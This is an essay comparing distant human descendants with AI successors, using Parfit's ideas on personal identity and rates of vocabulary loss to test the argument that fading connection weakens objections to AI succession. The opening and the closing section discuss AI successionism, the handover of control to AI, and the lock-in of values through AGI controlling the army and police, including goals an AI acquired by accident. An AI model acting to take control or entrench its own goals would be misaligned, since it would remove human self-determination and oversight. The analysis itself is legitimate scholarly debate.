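# Fading connection over deep time: distant human descendants and AI successors compared

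## The argument and the ideas it needs

The argument from fading connection is a reply to one objection against letting artificial intelligence inherit the world. The objection is that leaving the future to AI systems would be worse because they would not be connected to us as our descendants are. The reply is that humans a million years from now would have almost no psychological connection to us either. This raises the question of whether a weak connection to us would count against AIs in particular.

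AI successors are AI systems that would have the place in the world and the influence over the future that humans have now. This could happen in two ways. Humans might disappear, an outcome a few people welcome. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes the news site Vox's description of "AI successionists" as people who regard AI as "our rightful heir" and would hand over the world even if that meant human extinction. Or humans might live on, perhaps in comfort, while AIs decide where civilisation goes. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, calls this second prospect "handover" and reports from San Francisco that many people close to AI development count it among the better outcomes. Outright successionism seemed much rarer to Teslo.

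People now debate both ideas publicly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, a 2026 paper on how humanity might lose control of AI, notes that proposals for AIs to succeed us have gradually gained momentum. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases think it should. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected that account of his own views the same day. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* his reply that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. Most of this dispute is about consent and control. The objection from connection is separate and would still apply if everyone alive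 had consented.

### The argument in five steps

The argument appears to have no standard statement. Its parts come from the philosopher Derek Parfit's work on personal identity, later writing on whether to discount the future, and the recent debate on AI succession. It compares a human line with an AI line. The human line is the succession of human generations and whatever they become through birth, culture and self-modification. The AI line is the succession of AI systems that begins with systems that humans made.

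1. AI successors would lack the connection to us that our descendants have, and this counts specially against letting them take our descendants' place.
2. In the human line, connection to us fades with each generation.
3. Over a million years it falls close to nothing.
4. We do not think that this disqualifies the humans of that time from inheriting the world.
5. So lack of connection does not specially disqualify AI successors either.

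Step 1, the objection itself, combines a factual claim (AIs would lack something that descendants have) with a moral one (the lack matters). Steps 2 and 3 are factual, although we can't check them until we decide what counts as connection. Step 4 is a moral judgement. The move to step 5 needs a further moral assumption that is easy to miss, namely that the same lack deserves the same weight wherever it occurs.

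The word "specially" is important here. Suppose a club turns away an applicant because he never met its founder. If none of the members under sixty met the founder either, and nobody proposes to expel them, the club has given a poor reason. It may still have excellent reasons that it hasn't given, such as that he may be a thief.

The conclusion about AIs is just as limited, because it removes one objection to AI succession without showing that succession would be good. AIs might have no experiences, and then a world with only AIs would contain nobody whose life went well. They might be cruel, or might replace people by killing them. A reader could accept all five steps and still oppose AI succession on any of these grounds.

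One can avoid the argument's conclusion in three ways. The first is to give up step 4 and hold that very distant humans do have a weaker claim on the future than our grandchildren. This also restores consistency, but many people will find the view hard to accept. The second is to argue that timing matters. AI successors might arrive within the lifetime of people now living, when the humans they would displace are still our children and grandchildren. Even if our connection to humans will be weak by the year one million, that does not obviously excuse a weak connection to our successors in 2100. The third is to say that the connection that matters does not fade. To see whether that is possible, we need a distinction drawn by Parfit.

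### Connectedness and continuity

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) started from what he called "direct" psychological relations, such as those between an experience and the later memory of it, between an intention and the act that carries it out, and between different expressions of a lasting character trait. A mind at one time is psychologically connected to a mind at another when direct relations like these hold between them. It is psychologically continuous with the other mind when an overlapping chain of such relations links them.

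Take an old man who remembers his middle age but not his childhood, though in middle age he remembered his childhood well. Between the old man and the child there is no direct link of memory. There is a chain, because the old man's memory reaches back to the man of fifty, and the memory of the man of fifty reached back to the child. So, as far as memory goes, the old man is continuous with the child without being connected to him. (He may still have the child's temper, which would be a direct link of another sort.)

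Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, used a version of this example against John Locke, who had tied personal identity to consciousness of one's past. In Reid's story, a boy is flogged at school, later captures an enemy flag as an officer, and eventually becomes a general who remembers capturing the flag but not being flogged. Reid objected that, on Locke's view, the general both is and is not the person who was flogged. The difficulty arises because identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C) but direct memory is not. The University of Notre Dame's *Parfit on theories of personal identity* explains that Parfit's distinction removes this difficulty because continuity is transitive, even though connectedness is not.

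MIT OpenCourseWare's *Parfit on Personal Identity* formally defines continuity as the "ancestral" of connectedness. The term comes from family trees, where someone is my ancestor if a series of people leads from that person to me and each is a parent of the next. Similarly, A is continuous with Z if a series leads from A to Z and each member is connected to the next. The series can have two links or forty thousand, as long as none is missing.

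Connectedness also comes in degrees, since the links between two times can be many or few, strong or weak. Parfit drew a comparison with kinship. In one sense, a remote cousin is as much our relative as our mother is. In another, some relatives are more closely related to us than others, and closeness is a matter of degree. He used "continuous with" in the first, all-or-nothing way and "connected to" in the second, but added that continuity is by nature a matter of degree too, because it is built from connections that vary in strength.

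The argument depends nearly entirely on which of the two relations one has in mind. The fading of connectedness in the human line is a relevant answer to the objection that AI successors would lack connectedness to us, but not to the objection that they would break a chain. A human line in which each generation is connected to the next remains continuous with us however far it runs. In The Conversation's *Cyborgs v holdout humans*, Anders Sandberg describes people who prize "the human project", an unbroken line of descent from the Stone Age into the far future. He expects that they would accept humans who evolve into strange new forms but would regard software people and AI as going too far. The third step of the argument could be true without answering their objection.

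Parfit gave connectedness more weight than continuity in judging what matters in a person's survival. His example of imagined beings with everlasting bodies helps explain why. But this does not show that connectedness is also what matters in the survival of a lineage. A chain of continuity may also link us to future AIs, which the economist Robin Hanson calls "literally our descendants" in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023).

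A further difficulty is that Parfit defined both relations for the life of one person. Nobody inherits their grandmother's memory of her wedding. If only first-hand memory counted, there would be no connection between generations to fade over a million years, and our own children would be as unconnected to us as any machine. The argument therefore needs a wider list of links. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* includes beliefs and desires, and perhaps attitudes and character traits, among the mental contents that can persist through time. These pass from parents to children far more readily than memories do. A daughter can also carry out a plan that her mother left unfinished, which is at least close to one of Parfit's direct relations.

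Parfit's comparison of persons with nations supports the same conclusion. The survival of a nation, he wrote, just involves certain continuities, such as those of a people and a political system, and these can weaken, as they did in England at the Norman Conquest. Once we know how far they weakened, there is no further fact to discover about whether the old nation "really" survived. We can also describe its history as that of several successive nations, with connections between them that are the same in kind but different in degree. Similarly, it seems we could describe humanity over a million years as one humanity or as a long series of them, and the facts about what passed from each to the next would be the same.

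But Parfit noted that even when two relations share a form, a critic can still "appeal to the difference in their content". Some moral claims make sense for successive generations and some perhaps do not. We might inherit our parents' commitments, for example, but it may not even be intelligible that we deserve punishment for all their crimes. The same caution applies to comparing distant humans with AIs. Even if both were equally weakly connected to us, someone could hold that the few remaining human links are of a better kind.

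Parfit does supply a moral assumption that can support the argument. He suggested that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, it is more plausible to claim that it has less importance, and in extreme cases none. He did not defend this assumption, and said only that most of us already apply it in many places, for instance when we think we owe less special help to distant relatives than to close ones. Anyone who accepts it has a reason to think that a connection to humans a million years away adds very little, though someone who rejects it can say that being human is enough at any distance.

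### Time, and concern for the far future

Two more terms need fixing, because both bear on whether distant humans have a full claim on us.

Pure time preference means giving a person's welfare less weight only because it comes later, not because it is less certain or because later people will be richer. Parfit reported the common belief that an event's timing "cannot be morally significant" when it leaves the event itself unchanged.

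Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The case for it rests largely on how many people may live in that future, nearly all of whom would be complete strangers to us.

Distance in time and weak connection are different things, but they are easy to confuse in the human line because later descendants are also less connected to us. An AI that starts running next week is close to us in time, whatever its mind is like. Someone who gave less weight to later lives only because they come later would have no reason to treat that AI differently from a baby born on the same day.

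### A million years

By Sandberg's figures, *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years and a typical mammal species lasts about a million, so our species is less than a third of the way through a typical span. At 25 years per generation, our past covers about 12,000 generations, and a million years would cover 40,000. The roughly 5,000 years since people began to write cover 200 generations, or 0.5% of the number in a million years. A million years from now, our species would be 1.3 million years old, somewhat past the usual span for a mammal species.

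A species can go extinct, but it can also split into several species or change into something else. Sandberg credits the novelist H. G. Wells with seeing that all three were possible for humans, and thinks technology makes each more likely than biology alone would.

The argument applies only if humanity survives in some form, since extinction would leave no distant humans to compare with AIs. Gradual change of the whole species suits the argument best, because every generation resembles its parents but the last hardly resembles us.

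Splitting, which Sandberg considers the most likely course, is more awkward. Sandberg imagines some people enhancing themselves, over generations or through repeated upgrades, until they form one or more "posthuman" species, while others refuse and call themselves the real humans. Some might go further and copy their brains into computers as working software. In the forecast for the year one million, some humans still look more or less like us, though there are fewer of them than today, and they live alongside trillions of artificial minds. In such a world, connection to us would have faded unevenly. It might be fairly strong among those who refused enhancement and close to nothing among the descendants of those who gave up their biological bodies, although both groups belong to the human line by the definition above.

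The software people also show how similar human descendants and AI successors could become. Torres distinguishes a future in which our own evolutionary lineage transforms itself, by enhancement and digitisation, from one in which digital beings with no evolutionary relation to us take our place, and argues that ordinary humans would die out in either. The distinction is clear about origins but leaves open how much either kind of being would think like us. After a few thousand rounds of revision, a digital descendant of ours might think no more like us than an AI does, and anyone who still preferred the descendant would have to give a reason other than likeness.

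To judge the argument, we therefore have to choose which connection to measure, then ask how fast it fades and whether our descendants' values would drift as far from ours as an AI's would. We also have to distinguish weak connection from distance in time, and decide how much a special tie may add to what we owe everyone. Our conclusion then has to be consistent with our reasons for caring about the distant future.

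## Choosing which connection to measure

The difference between connectedness and continuity is hard to see within one human life, because most of us stay fairly well connected to ourselves from one decade to the next. Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, illustrated the difference with imaginary beings whose histories last much longer. These beings are the closest thing in his early papers to a lineage that lasts a million years.

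The paper starts with a case in which a surgeon halves someone's brain and puts each half into a new body. Both of the people who wake up have the original person's character and seem to remember that person's life. They are two different people, so they cannot both be identical with the original. But if the surgeon had transplanted one half and destroyed the other, we would say the original person had survived. Parfit asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" He concluded that the original person's relation to each of the two contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, even though it is not identity.

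To describe that relation, Parfit needed a kind of memory that can cross from one person to another. A person quasi-remembers an experience if they have a belief that seems like a memory of it, someone really had the experience, and the belief depends on the experience in the way that memories do. Every ordinary memory is therefore a quasi-memory, but the two people who wake from the operation also quasi-remember a childhood that neither of them had. He treated intentions in the same way. Before the operation, the original person can quasi-intend to continue a career as one of the two and to try something new as the other. This link is direct, in that forming the intention is enough to get the later person to act on it, whereas we have to persuade other people.

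### Beings that divide

Parfit next imagined beings just like us except that they reproduce by dividing. A splits into B+1 and B+2, each of those splits again, and so on up to B+30, the last member of the fourth generation. Every division is like the operation, so A's relation to B+1 and B+2 is as good as survival.

A is also continuous with B+30. B+2 acts on A's intentions, B+6 acts on B+2's, and so on down the tree. B+30 quasi-remembers the life of B+14, who quasi-remembers the life of B+6, and so on back to A. But if these beings are like us, their memories fade, their ambitions give way to new ones, and their characters slowly change. The further along the tree an individual is, the fewer direct relations it has to A, and B+30 may have none.

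Parfit added that A is as close to B+1 as A is today to himself tomorrow, and "as distant from B+30 as I am from my great-great-grandson". The generations match, since B+30 is four divisions from A and a great-great-grandson is four births from his ancestor. At 25 years per generation, four births take a century. If connection has run out by then, we have none with the remaining 39,996 of the 40,000 generations in the next million years.

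The great-great-grandson is as distant as B+30, and he also lacks the chain of memories and intentions that leads from A to B+30. Each division passes these on, but a birth does not.

Parfit used different terms for continuity and connectedness. Everyone further down A's tree is a "descendant self" of A, which implies only continuity. A's "future selves" are those to whom A is connected, to any degree. Looking back, one of these beings might speak of its most recent self, a distant self, someone who is hardly a past self because only a few quasi-memories remain, and finally an "ancestral self". B+30 is a descendant self of A but need not be a future self to any degree.

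Continuity is even less informative among beings who fuse every autumn and divide every spring. Parfit noted that their lines of descent overlap so much that everyone alive before some date may be an ancestral self of everyone alive after some later date. The term "ancestral self" then applies too widely to be of much use. Human ancestry and culture also mix, so over a long enough period a chain may connect almost anyone whose line or ideas survive to almost everyone alive. We could infer very little from the existence of such a chain about how much was passed down.

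The last of these imaginary beings neither divide nor fuse. Their bodies last forever but slowly change in appearance, and direct psychological relations hold only over limited periods. Such a being could call itself immortal, since its chain never breaks. But if it said "I spent a period doing such and such", its hearers could not assume that it remembered the period, that its character had been at all similar then, or that it was still carrying out any of its old plans. So Parfit thought it would do better to use "I" only for the times to which it is closely connected, and to speak of "earlier selves" before that. The speaker could choose where to draw the line, but the facts about the links would not depend on that choice.

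A species that lasted a million years would be in a similar position. We could call all 40,000 of its generations "humanity", but nobody could infer from the name that the last generation shared any particular belief, memory or aim with us.

### The strict relation and the wide relation

If we count only the direct relations of memory, intention and character that Parfit listed, even parents and children have almost no connection. No child quasi-remembers a parent's youth. A daughter may finish her mother's book, but the mother cannot bring that about just by intending it, so the link is not direct in the required sense. Character is the best candidate for a direct connection between different people. A boy may have his grandmother's temper, but his outbursts and hers seem to express two similar traits with a common cause rather than one lasting trait.

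The strict relation is fairly well defined, and it is the one Parfit's claims about survival apply to. But it makes distant humans' lack of connection too easy to show, since the same argument would apply to people born in 2150. People who say that AIs would lack the connection our descendants have surely don't believe they are unconnected to their own grandchildren. If someone answers them with the strict relation, they can fairly reply that they meant a different kind of connection.

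They probably meant a wider relation, made up of projects that later people carry on and of languages, institutions, knowledge and values passed from one generation to the next. Parfit himself came close to describing this relation in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, Karpus and Strasser (2025) cite his remark that death would break the more direct relations between his present experiences and future ones but leave various others in place. People would still remember his life, have thoughts influenced by his, and act on his advice.

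Karpus and Strasser suggest that "slivers" of someone's personhood can pass in this way to offspring, followers and readers. They propose that the recipient must sincerely adopt the belief or desire, and that it may also have to come, directly or indirectly, from the original person. A reader who is provoked into the opposite opinion has only been influenced by that person, and someone who reaches the same opinion independently has no link to them.

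These conditions make the wide relation less vague than it first appears. If people in the year one million value honesty because a tradition passed that value down from us, the value connects them to us. If the tradition died out and they came to value honesty independently, they only resemble us, as an honest alien would.

But this is no longer what Parfit described. In his account, direct relations make it plausible to speak of survival, and most of what passes between generations is not direct. Karpus and Strasser admit that their proposal may seem absurd, since it suggests that parts of Jesus and Muhammad continue to exist in those who follow their teachings. One could respond by rejecting the starting point, by also requiring consciousness or autonomy, or by accepting the implication and adding that such small parts do not amount to a person. The last response does little to weaken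 the argument from fading connection, which requires only that something of ours reaches our descendants, not that they will be us.

The wide relation also doesn't follow family lines. A childless teacher may pass on more to her pupils than a father does to a son who has rejected his values. A relation loose enough to include our distant descendants also includes anyone who learns from us, related or not.

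Measuring connection also means deciding how much weight to give each of its strands, since one can last when another is lost. In one of Parfit's examples from 1973, a young nineteenth-century Russian who will one day inherit vast estates intends to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her to think of a husband without those ideals as a later self and not as him. The older man might still remember signing the document, but in the young man's eyes this would not make up for the lost ideals. Others would weigh memory more heavily, and we face a similar choice about whole populations. Distant humans who spoke a language descended from ours but shared none of our ideals would be fairly well connected to us if we gave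 language a lot of weight, and hardly at all if we cared mainly about ideals.

### Nations as a test

The comparison with nations somewhat supports the wide relation. Parfit (1982) holds in *Personal Identity and Rationality* that a nation's survival consists in demographic, territorial, cultural and political continuities. None of these requires a citizen today to remember anything a citizen did four centuries ago. A group can therefore persist, to some degree, through what its members hand on, even when its early and late members have no direct psychological relations.

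We can partly choose how far back a nation's history goes. Parfit's example was the Roman period, which is part of England's history if we call the country "England" at that time, but not if we call it "Roman Britain".

We can apply the same four continuities to both lines. The human line keeps demographic continuity for as long as people have children, however strange those children become, while the AI line lacks it from the start. Both lines could occupy the same territory, and either could preserve or abandon our culture and political institutions. Only demographic continuity separates the lines by definition, and it is not psychological. Pointing out that psychological connection fades therefore doesn't answer someone who relies entirely on demographic continuity, just as it doesn't answer those who prize the unbroken human project.

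Parfit's 1982 extension of his comparison with kinship suggests a limit to what descent alone can support. Since Darwin, we have known that even the birds outside his window are his relatives, "*n*th cousins *m* times removed", but neither they nor his human cousins have a claim to as large a share of his estate as his children do. Similarly, people in the year one million may be just as much our descendants as our grandchildren are, without being as close to us. This is an objection to anyone who defends the importance of descent by appeal to closeness, though it will not persuade someone who thinks that descent matters equally at any distance.

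Parfit held that persons are like nations, in that neither exists separately from the things that compose it. But he rejected the reverse idea, that a nation or any other group is like a person, which he thought superficially true at best of societies and absurd of mankind as a whole. If he was right, we can't describe the replacement of humanity as the death of one enormous person, or apply his claims about one person's survival directly to a species. The example of nations shows that the wide relation makes sense, but we need a separate argument to establish how much it matters.

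### Whether an AI can be connected to us

The proposals for AI successors with human minds begin with the threat of extinction. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) imagine a slow catastrophe, such as runaway climate change, in which humanity has time to prepare heirs, humanoid robots running on AI that reproduce our salient characteristics. They say these successors should have some psychological continuity with humans, because all or some of their mental states would match ours in function. They describe two kinds of successor.

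An AI could be the successor of a particular person. Its makers would give it many of that person's memories, as stories, images, sounds and smells, and would extract the main character traits from the record of the person's life. An AI could also be a general successor with no single original. Instead of a personal past, it would have knowledge of our world and of typical human experiences, perhaps those of outstanding individuals.

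An AI successor modelled on a particular person might stand in the strict relation to that person. The 1971 definition makes this difficult because it requires a quasi-memory to depend on the experience in the same way as a memory does, and a robot with recordings of someone's wedding seems closer to a biographer. But Karpus and Strasser point out that by 1984 Parfit accepted any cause as the right kind of cause. Beliefs that a robot acquired from recordings could then count as quasi-memories if they worked in the robot as memories do. In that case, an AI replica of a woman could be more strictly connected to her than her daughter is.

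Existing replicas are a long way from that. Karpus and Strasser describe an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-3, an early language model, on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, with his consent. Even experts found it difficult to tell the model's answers to philosophical questions from Dennett's own, and people without philosophical training did no better than chance. This is evidence that a model can imitate someone's published opinions, but not that it has the person's memories or intentions. Karpus and Strasser expect the connection between a person and a replica to be weaker, in most cases, than the connection between the same person at two different times.

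A general successor can have only the wide relation to us, even though Lavazza and Vilaça use the word "continuity" for both kinds. No particular person had the "typical" experiences it draws on. In a reply to Walter Glannon, Lavazza and Vilaça explain that they mean an AI instructed to have human dispositions and to share certain of our values and goals, not an uploaded mind. Matching dispositions alone would only make the AI similar to us, like the honest alien. They count as a connection because humans would have taught them to the machines.

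The makers would also choose which human traits to pass on. Lavazza and Vilaça want successors that are rational, averse to harming others and appreciative of what humans appreciate, in a society with as few of our present flaws as possible. The better this worked, the less the successors would resemble actual people. The connection might still be strong if we gave ideals more weight than other traits, much as the young Russian would have preferred an heir who shared his socialism to an older self who had dropped it.

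All of this assumes that an AI has mental states to connect. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on Lavazza and Vilaça, Erler (2024) argues that psychological continuity could hold even if the successors were not conscious. A chain of connected mental states doesn't require an unbroken stream of consciousness, which humans don't have anyway. If we can define beliefs, desires and memories purely by what they do, a system without conscious experience could have them, and a person might survive as what Erler calls an "AI zombie".

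Erler finds the idea coherent but considers the assumptions behind it disputed and not fully persuasive. Erler also doubts that such survival would be worth much, and suggests that few of us would want extra years as a kind of sleepwalker, unaware of everything we did, even if we completed a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. This doubt is about the value of the successors' existence, so one could share it and still accept that they were continuous with us.

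Karpus and Strasser leave open whether connection requires consciousness. If it does not, an unconscious replica can carry at least a small part of a person. If it does, the replica itself carries nothing, but it can still pass something on to conscious people, as a book does. In that case, no member of an entirely unconscious AI line could carry any part of us or receive anything passed on from us.

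Some philosophers ask the stronger question of whether an AI could be one of us. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli shows that the answer varies with the theory of what we are. If we are essentially living organisms, no non-biological AI could qualify, whatever its mind was like. If we are minds, and minds depend on how a system functions rather than what it is made of, some AIs could qualify. Sauchelli doubts that present AI systems do, because he is not convinced that digital systems can have our kind of consciousness.

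Sauchelli also imagines descendants who belong to a new species but understand most of our culture and speak some of our languages, and suspects that at least some people who study extinction would not count this as our extinction. That seems right, but Sauchelli stipulates that the descendants' minds remain relevantly similar to ours. We can therefore infer little from the example about descendants who have lost that similarity, and we could stipulate the same similarity for an AI.

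### Using one standard for both lines

It is easy to change standards halfway through the comparison. Someone might say that our descendants will carry us forward because each generation raises the next, whereas an AI has none of our memories and never shared our lives. This judges the descendants by a chain of connections but the AI by its direct links to us. The humans of the year one million won't have any of our memories either. If a chain is enough for them, we also have to ask whether the first AIs took anything up from us and passed it on.

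Defenders of AI succession can make the same mistake in reverse. They may stress that distant humans will share almost nothing with us, then call AIs our children because we made and taught them. That judges the humans by their direct links to us and the AIs by a chain of links. The results below apply the same standard to both.

| Standard | Humans in a million years | AI successors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
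| Strict connectedness | Close to zero, as it already is within a century | Close to zero, except perhaps in early replicas of particular people | Nothing counts specially against AIs, but deep time adds nothing |
| Strict continuity | Hardly survives a single birth | Absent, unless a line begins with replicas | Nothing counts specially against AIs |
| Wide connectedness | Shrinks as language, knowledge and values change | Depends on what the first systems adopt and what later ones keep | Depends on the amounts and on the dates compared |
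| Wide continuity | Holds while each generation learns from the one before | Holds if the first systems really adopt something of ours and each hands something on | Nothing counts specially against AIs if the first link holds |

Descendants as such have no advantage over AIs on either strict standard. Anyone who thinks our grandchildren are connected to us in a way that matters will therefore measure the wide relation instead.

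Under wide continuity, the comparison depends mostly on the link between humans and the first AIs. If those systems have no beliefs or values and merely produce text that resembles ours, the chain breaks there, and the objection to AI successors stands however far the human line has drifted. If they do have beliefs and values that they learned from us, the chain reaches them as it reaches our children. The fading of connection over a million years makes no difference in either case, because a chain can stay unbroken even after everything first passed along it has disappeared.

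Wide connectedness is therefore the only one of the four standards on which a million years could change the conclusion. It is also the only one on which the objection to AIs could be partly right, since humans might start with more of what we value or lose it more slowly.

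## Estimating how fast connection fades and comparing the two lines

The simplest model of fading supposes that every generation keeps the same share, r, of the connection to us that the previous one had:

connection after n generations = start × r^n

If we set our own generation's connection at 1 and r at 0.9, the next three generations have 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has a unit for wide connectedness and r need not stay the same from one generation to the next. But they show how heavily the third step of the argument, that connection falls close to nothing over a million years, depends on r.

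If each of the 40,000 generations loses a thousandth of the connection it received (r = 0.999), about 4 × 10^-18 of the original remains, which is effectively nothing. If each loses a ten-thousandth (r = 0.9999), 1.8% remains. If each loses a hundred-thousandth (r = 0.99999), two thirds remains, and the humans of the year one million are far more connected to us than the argument assumes. The result depends on very small differences in r, which nobody has measured, so the claim that "almost none" of the connection remains is so far a guess.

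The rate is also hard to estimate from history. If connection had faded by a thousandth per generation over the 200 generations since people began to write, 82% of it would remain. If it had faded by a ten-thousandth, 98% would remain. To tell these rates apart, we would have to estimate how connected we are to the first scribes to within about ten percentage points.

### What vocabulary suggests about the rate

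Linguists have at least tried to measure such a rate for words. In the 1950s the American linguist Morris Swadesh proposed a method, called glottochronology, for dating when languages split, much as physicists date old wood by its carbon-14. He assumed that a language replaces its most basic words at a steady rate. Swadesh listed about 200 everyday meanings, such as "ashes", "louse", "to swim" and "two", and counted how many of the words for them in an old text still had the same meaning in the later language. He counted a word as kept if only its sound had changed.

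Old English and modern English are about a thousand years apart, and 85% of the words survived. Swadesh reasoned that at the same rate, a second thousand years would leave 85% of that 85%, or 72%. Over the two thousand years from Latin to modern Spanish, 70% survived, close to his estimate. In twelve such comparisons by several scholars, the share surviving per thousand years ranged from 76% (Middle Egyptian to Coptic) to 85% (English and Italian, among others).

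For a shorter list of 100 words, linguists generally use a rate of 86% per thousand years. At 25 years per generation, that makes r about 0.996. After 10,000 years, 22 of the 100 words would remain. After about 31,000 years we should expect fewer than one, and after a million years the surviving fraction would be 3 × 10^-66. *Evolution of the lexicon* (Serva, 2025) restates the model with a rate equivalent to about 87% per thousand years. That difference of less than one percentage point makes the surviving fraction after a million years some 50,000 times larger, but still effectively zero.

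Linguists dispute nearly every assumption behind these numbers. Guy's *Bases for New Methods in Glottochronology* (1982) cites Bergsland and Vogt's finding that even closely related languages can change at very different speeds. West Greenlandic kept 97.2% of its basic words per thousand years and East Greenlandic only 53.7%. At those rates, West Greenlandic would keep 75% of the list after 10,000 years and East Greenlandic 0.2%. Dyen, James and Cole compared 46 pairs of Austronesian languages and found that the rate also varies by word, with the chance of lasting a thousand years ranging from 99% for the word for "five" to 59% for "to play". *Stability of meanings versus rate of replacement of words* (2018) points out that researchers had long known the rate was not universal, yet most studies continued to treat it as if it were.

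Serva adds that historical events can speed up or slow down changes in vocabulary. Words changed quickly when new peoples entered the lands of the collapsing Roman Empire, and more slowly once there were standard national languages. Languages also borrow from each other, and scholars disagree about which words share an origin. Even without these problems, the word lists are so short that chance alone would make the estimated age of a split uncertain by about 49% at 300 years and 18% at 6,000.

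These disputes matter a great deal over 10,000 years but much less over a million, because at every measured rate almost none of the list would survive that long. At the West Greenlandic rate, less than a trillionth of the list would survive, and even the word for "five" would have only about one chance in 3,800 of surviving. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the data, however, since the longest of Swadesh's comparisons covers 23 centuries and a million years is more than 400 times as long.

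A more fundamental problem is that basic vocabulary is a poor sample of what we care about passing on. Swadesh wanted meanings that were "universal and non-cultural", and replaced "to speak" with "to say" because it was more stable. His list has no words for law, worship or promises. A people's word for honesty and how honest they are could also change independently.

Counting the words that survive on the list can also exaggerate likeness, because surviving words change form. Latin *caseum* became *queso* in Spanish and *cacio* in Italian. The Portuguese and Greek words for milk, *leite* and *gála*, descend from the same word, but only historical reconstruction can reveal this. Serva calculates that such gradual changes reshape a vocabulary about as much as replacement does. In the terms used earlier, the chain from *gála* back to its ancestor is intact, though a speaker at one end would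 not recognise the word at the other.

### The strand that fades most slowly

When some items are lost faster than others, the overall rate of loss slows over time, and this matters more here than it does in linguistics. Guy imagines a list in which half the words have a 90% chance of surviving each period and the other half have a 10% chance. After one period, 50% of the list survives. At a constant survival rate of 50%, 25% would remain after two periods and 12.5% after three. Instead, 41% and 36.5% remain, because nearly all the words left by then are the durable ones.

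This correction is modest when linguists date languages over a few thousand years. Guy calculates that two languages that split 5,000 years ago should share 13.3% of their basic words, while the simpler formula predicts 9.7%. Over a million years, the correction can determine the result. Suppose 99% of our connection to later generations fades at r = 0.99 and the other 1% at r = 0.99999. After 40,000 generations, the first part has vanished but two thirds of the second remains, so distant humans retain about 0.7% of the original connection. Someone who measured the total connection over the first few centuries would see only the fast decline.

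So whether distant humans have any connection to us depends mostly on whatever fades most slowly. If something never fades, connection falls towards a floor instead of zero:

connection after n generations = floor + (start − floor) × r^n

Human biology may limit how far connection fades between us and our distant descendants. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) traces the persistence of our values to the body, which has to regulate its metabolism, avoid injury and stay alive. On this account, current AI systems have only "acquired preferences", which are learned from outside and not held in place by any bodily need. If that is right, people in the year one million might still share some of our motives even if an AI line had drifted away from all of them.

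But this minimum connection lasts only as long as our descendants have bodies much like ours, and some of them may redesign their bodies or give them up entirely. It may also be weak. Distant humans would share our hunger and fear of injury, but animals such as badgers already share these, and few people would leave the future to them for that reason.

### Deliberate preservation

People also preserve things on purpose. Hebrew went unspoken for about 1,700 years, while readers and scribes preserved it in texts. *How individuals change language* (2021), a study of how words such as "the" and "a" appear and disappear in 52 languages, treats change in Hebrew as halted throughout that period. This is an assumption of the model rather than a measurement, though it is plausible that a language changes less when nobody learns it as a first language.

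Institutions can preserve values in a similar way. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill notes that the liberal values in the United States Constitution have lasted "in modified but recognisable form" for over 250 years. Values can also outlive the institutions that produced them. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) mentions research that traces present differences in values to past events whose institutional causes disappeared long ago.

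These cases show that r can be high for a while, but they are weak evidence about 40,000 generations. Hebrew went unspoken for 68 generations, and the Constitution has lasted about ten. Over ten generations, r = 0.999 would leave 99.0% and r = 0.9999 would leave 99.9%, a difference no historian could detect. The examples are also survivors, and we don't know how many texts and constitutions people meant to keep forever but lost.

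A clay tablet that nobody can read may last 100,000 years without passing on a single belief.

Digital copying makes it much easier to preserve the record almost perfectly. Suppose we store a file in three places and compare the copies regularly. If one copy develops an error, we can correct it from the other two, so an error becomes permanent only if at least two copies fail at the same point between checks. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at a given point between checks, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail there is about three in a trillion. More copies and more frequent checks reduce that chance further, but someone has to keep running the checks.

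Humans could use this for their libraries, or for themselves if they became software. For an AI line, the file can be the mind itself, including any values it has.

### Whether AI could hold values fixed

Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman develop this possibility at length in *AGI and Lock-In*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. MacAskill summarises their argument with the example of a dominant world power that wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. The power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then puts the AGI in charge of the army and police, or builds military and police machines that obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AGI in many places. As the working systems learn and change, it occasionally reloads an original copy to check that they still follow the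 original goals. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

This would deal with the causes that have so far made values change. Rulers die, they cannot choose the next generation's values, and they cannot build institutions that will reliably carry out their wishes after their death. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, observe that a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones. War and new inventions could still upset such a regime, but MacAskill thinks these disruptions may also end once one power dominates or there is little left to invent. He argues that a turbulent past is weak evidence of a turbulent future, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot.

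The first arrangement would only have to last long enough to secure a longer period after it. MacAskill describes a government that can secure itself for ten years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such periods would cover more than a million years. In our model, r would rise over time. If one generation lost 10% of its connection to us, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, with the loss continuing to halve, the remaining connection would never fall below about 81% of its original level.

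But locked-in values are not always ours. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in as a large drop in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. That feature could be a dictator's whims, or a goal that an AI picked up by accident in training. Perfect preservation only keeps connection at the level it had when the copying began, which may be zero.

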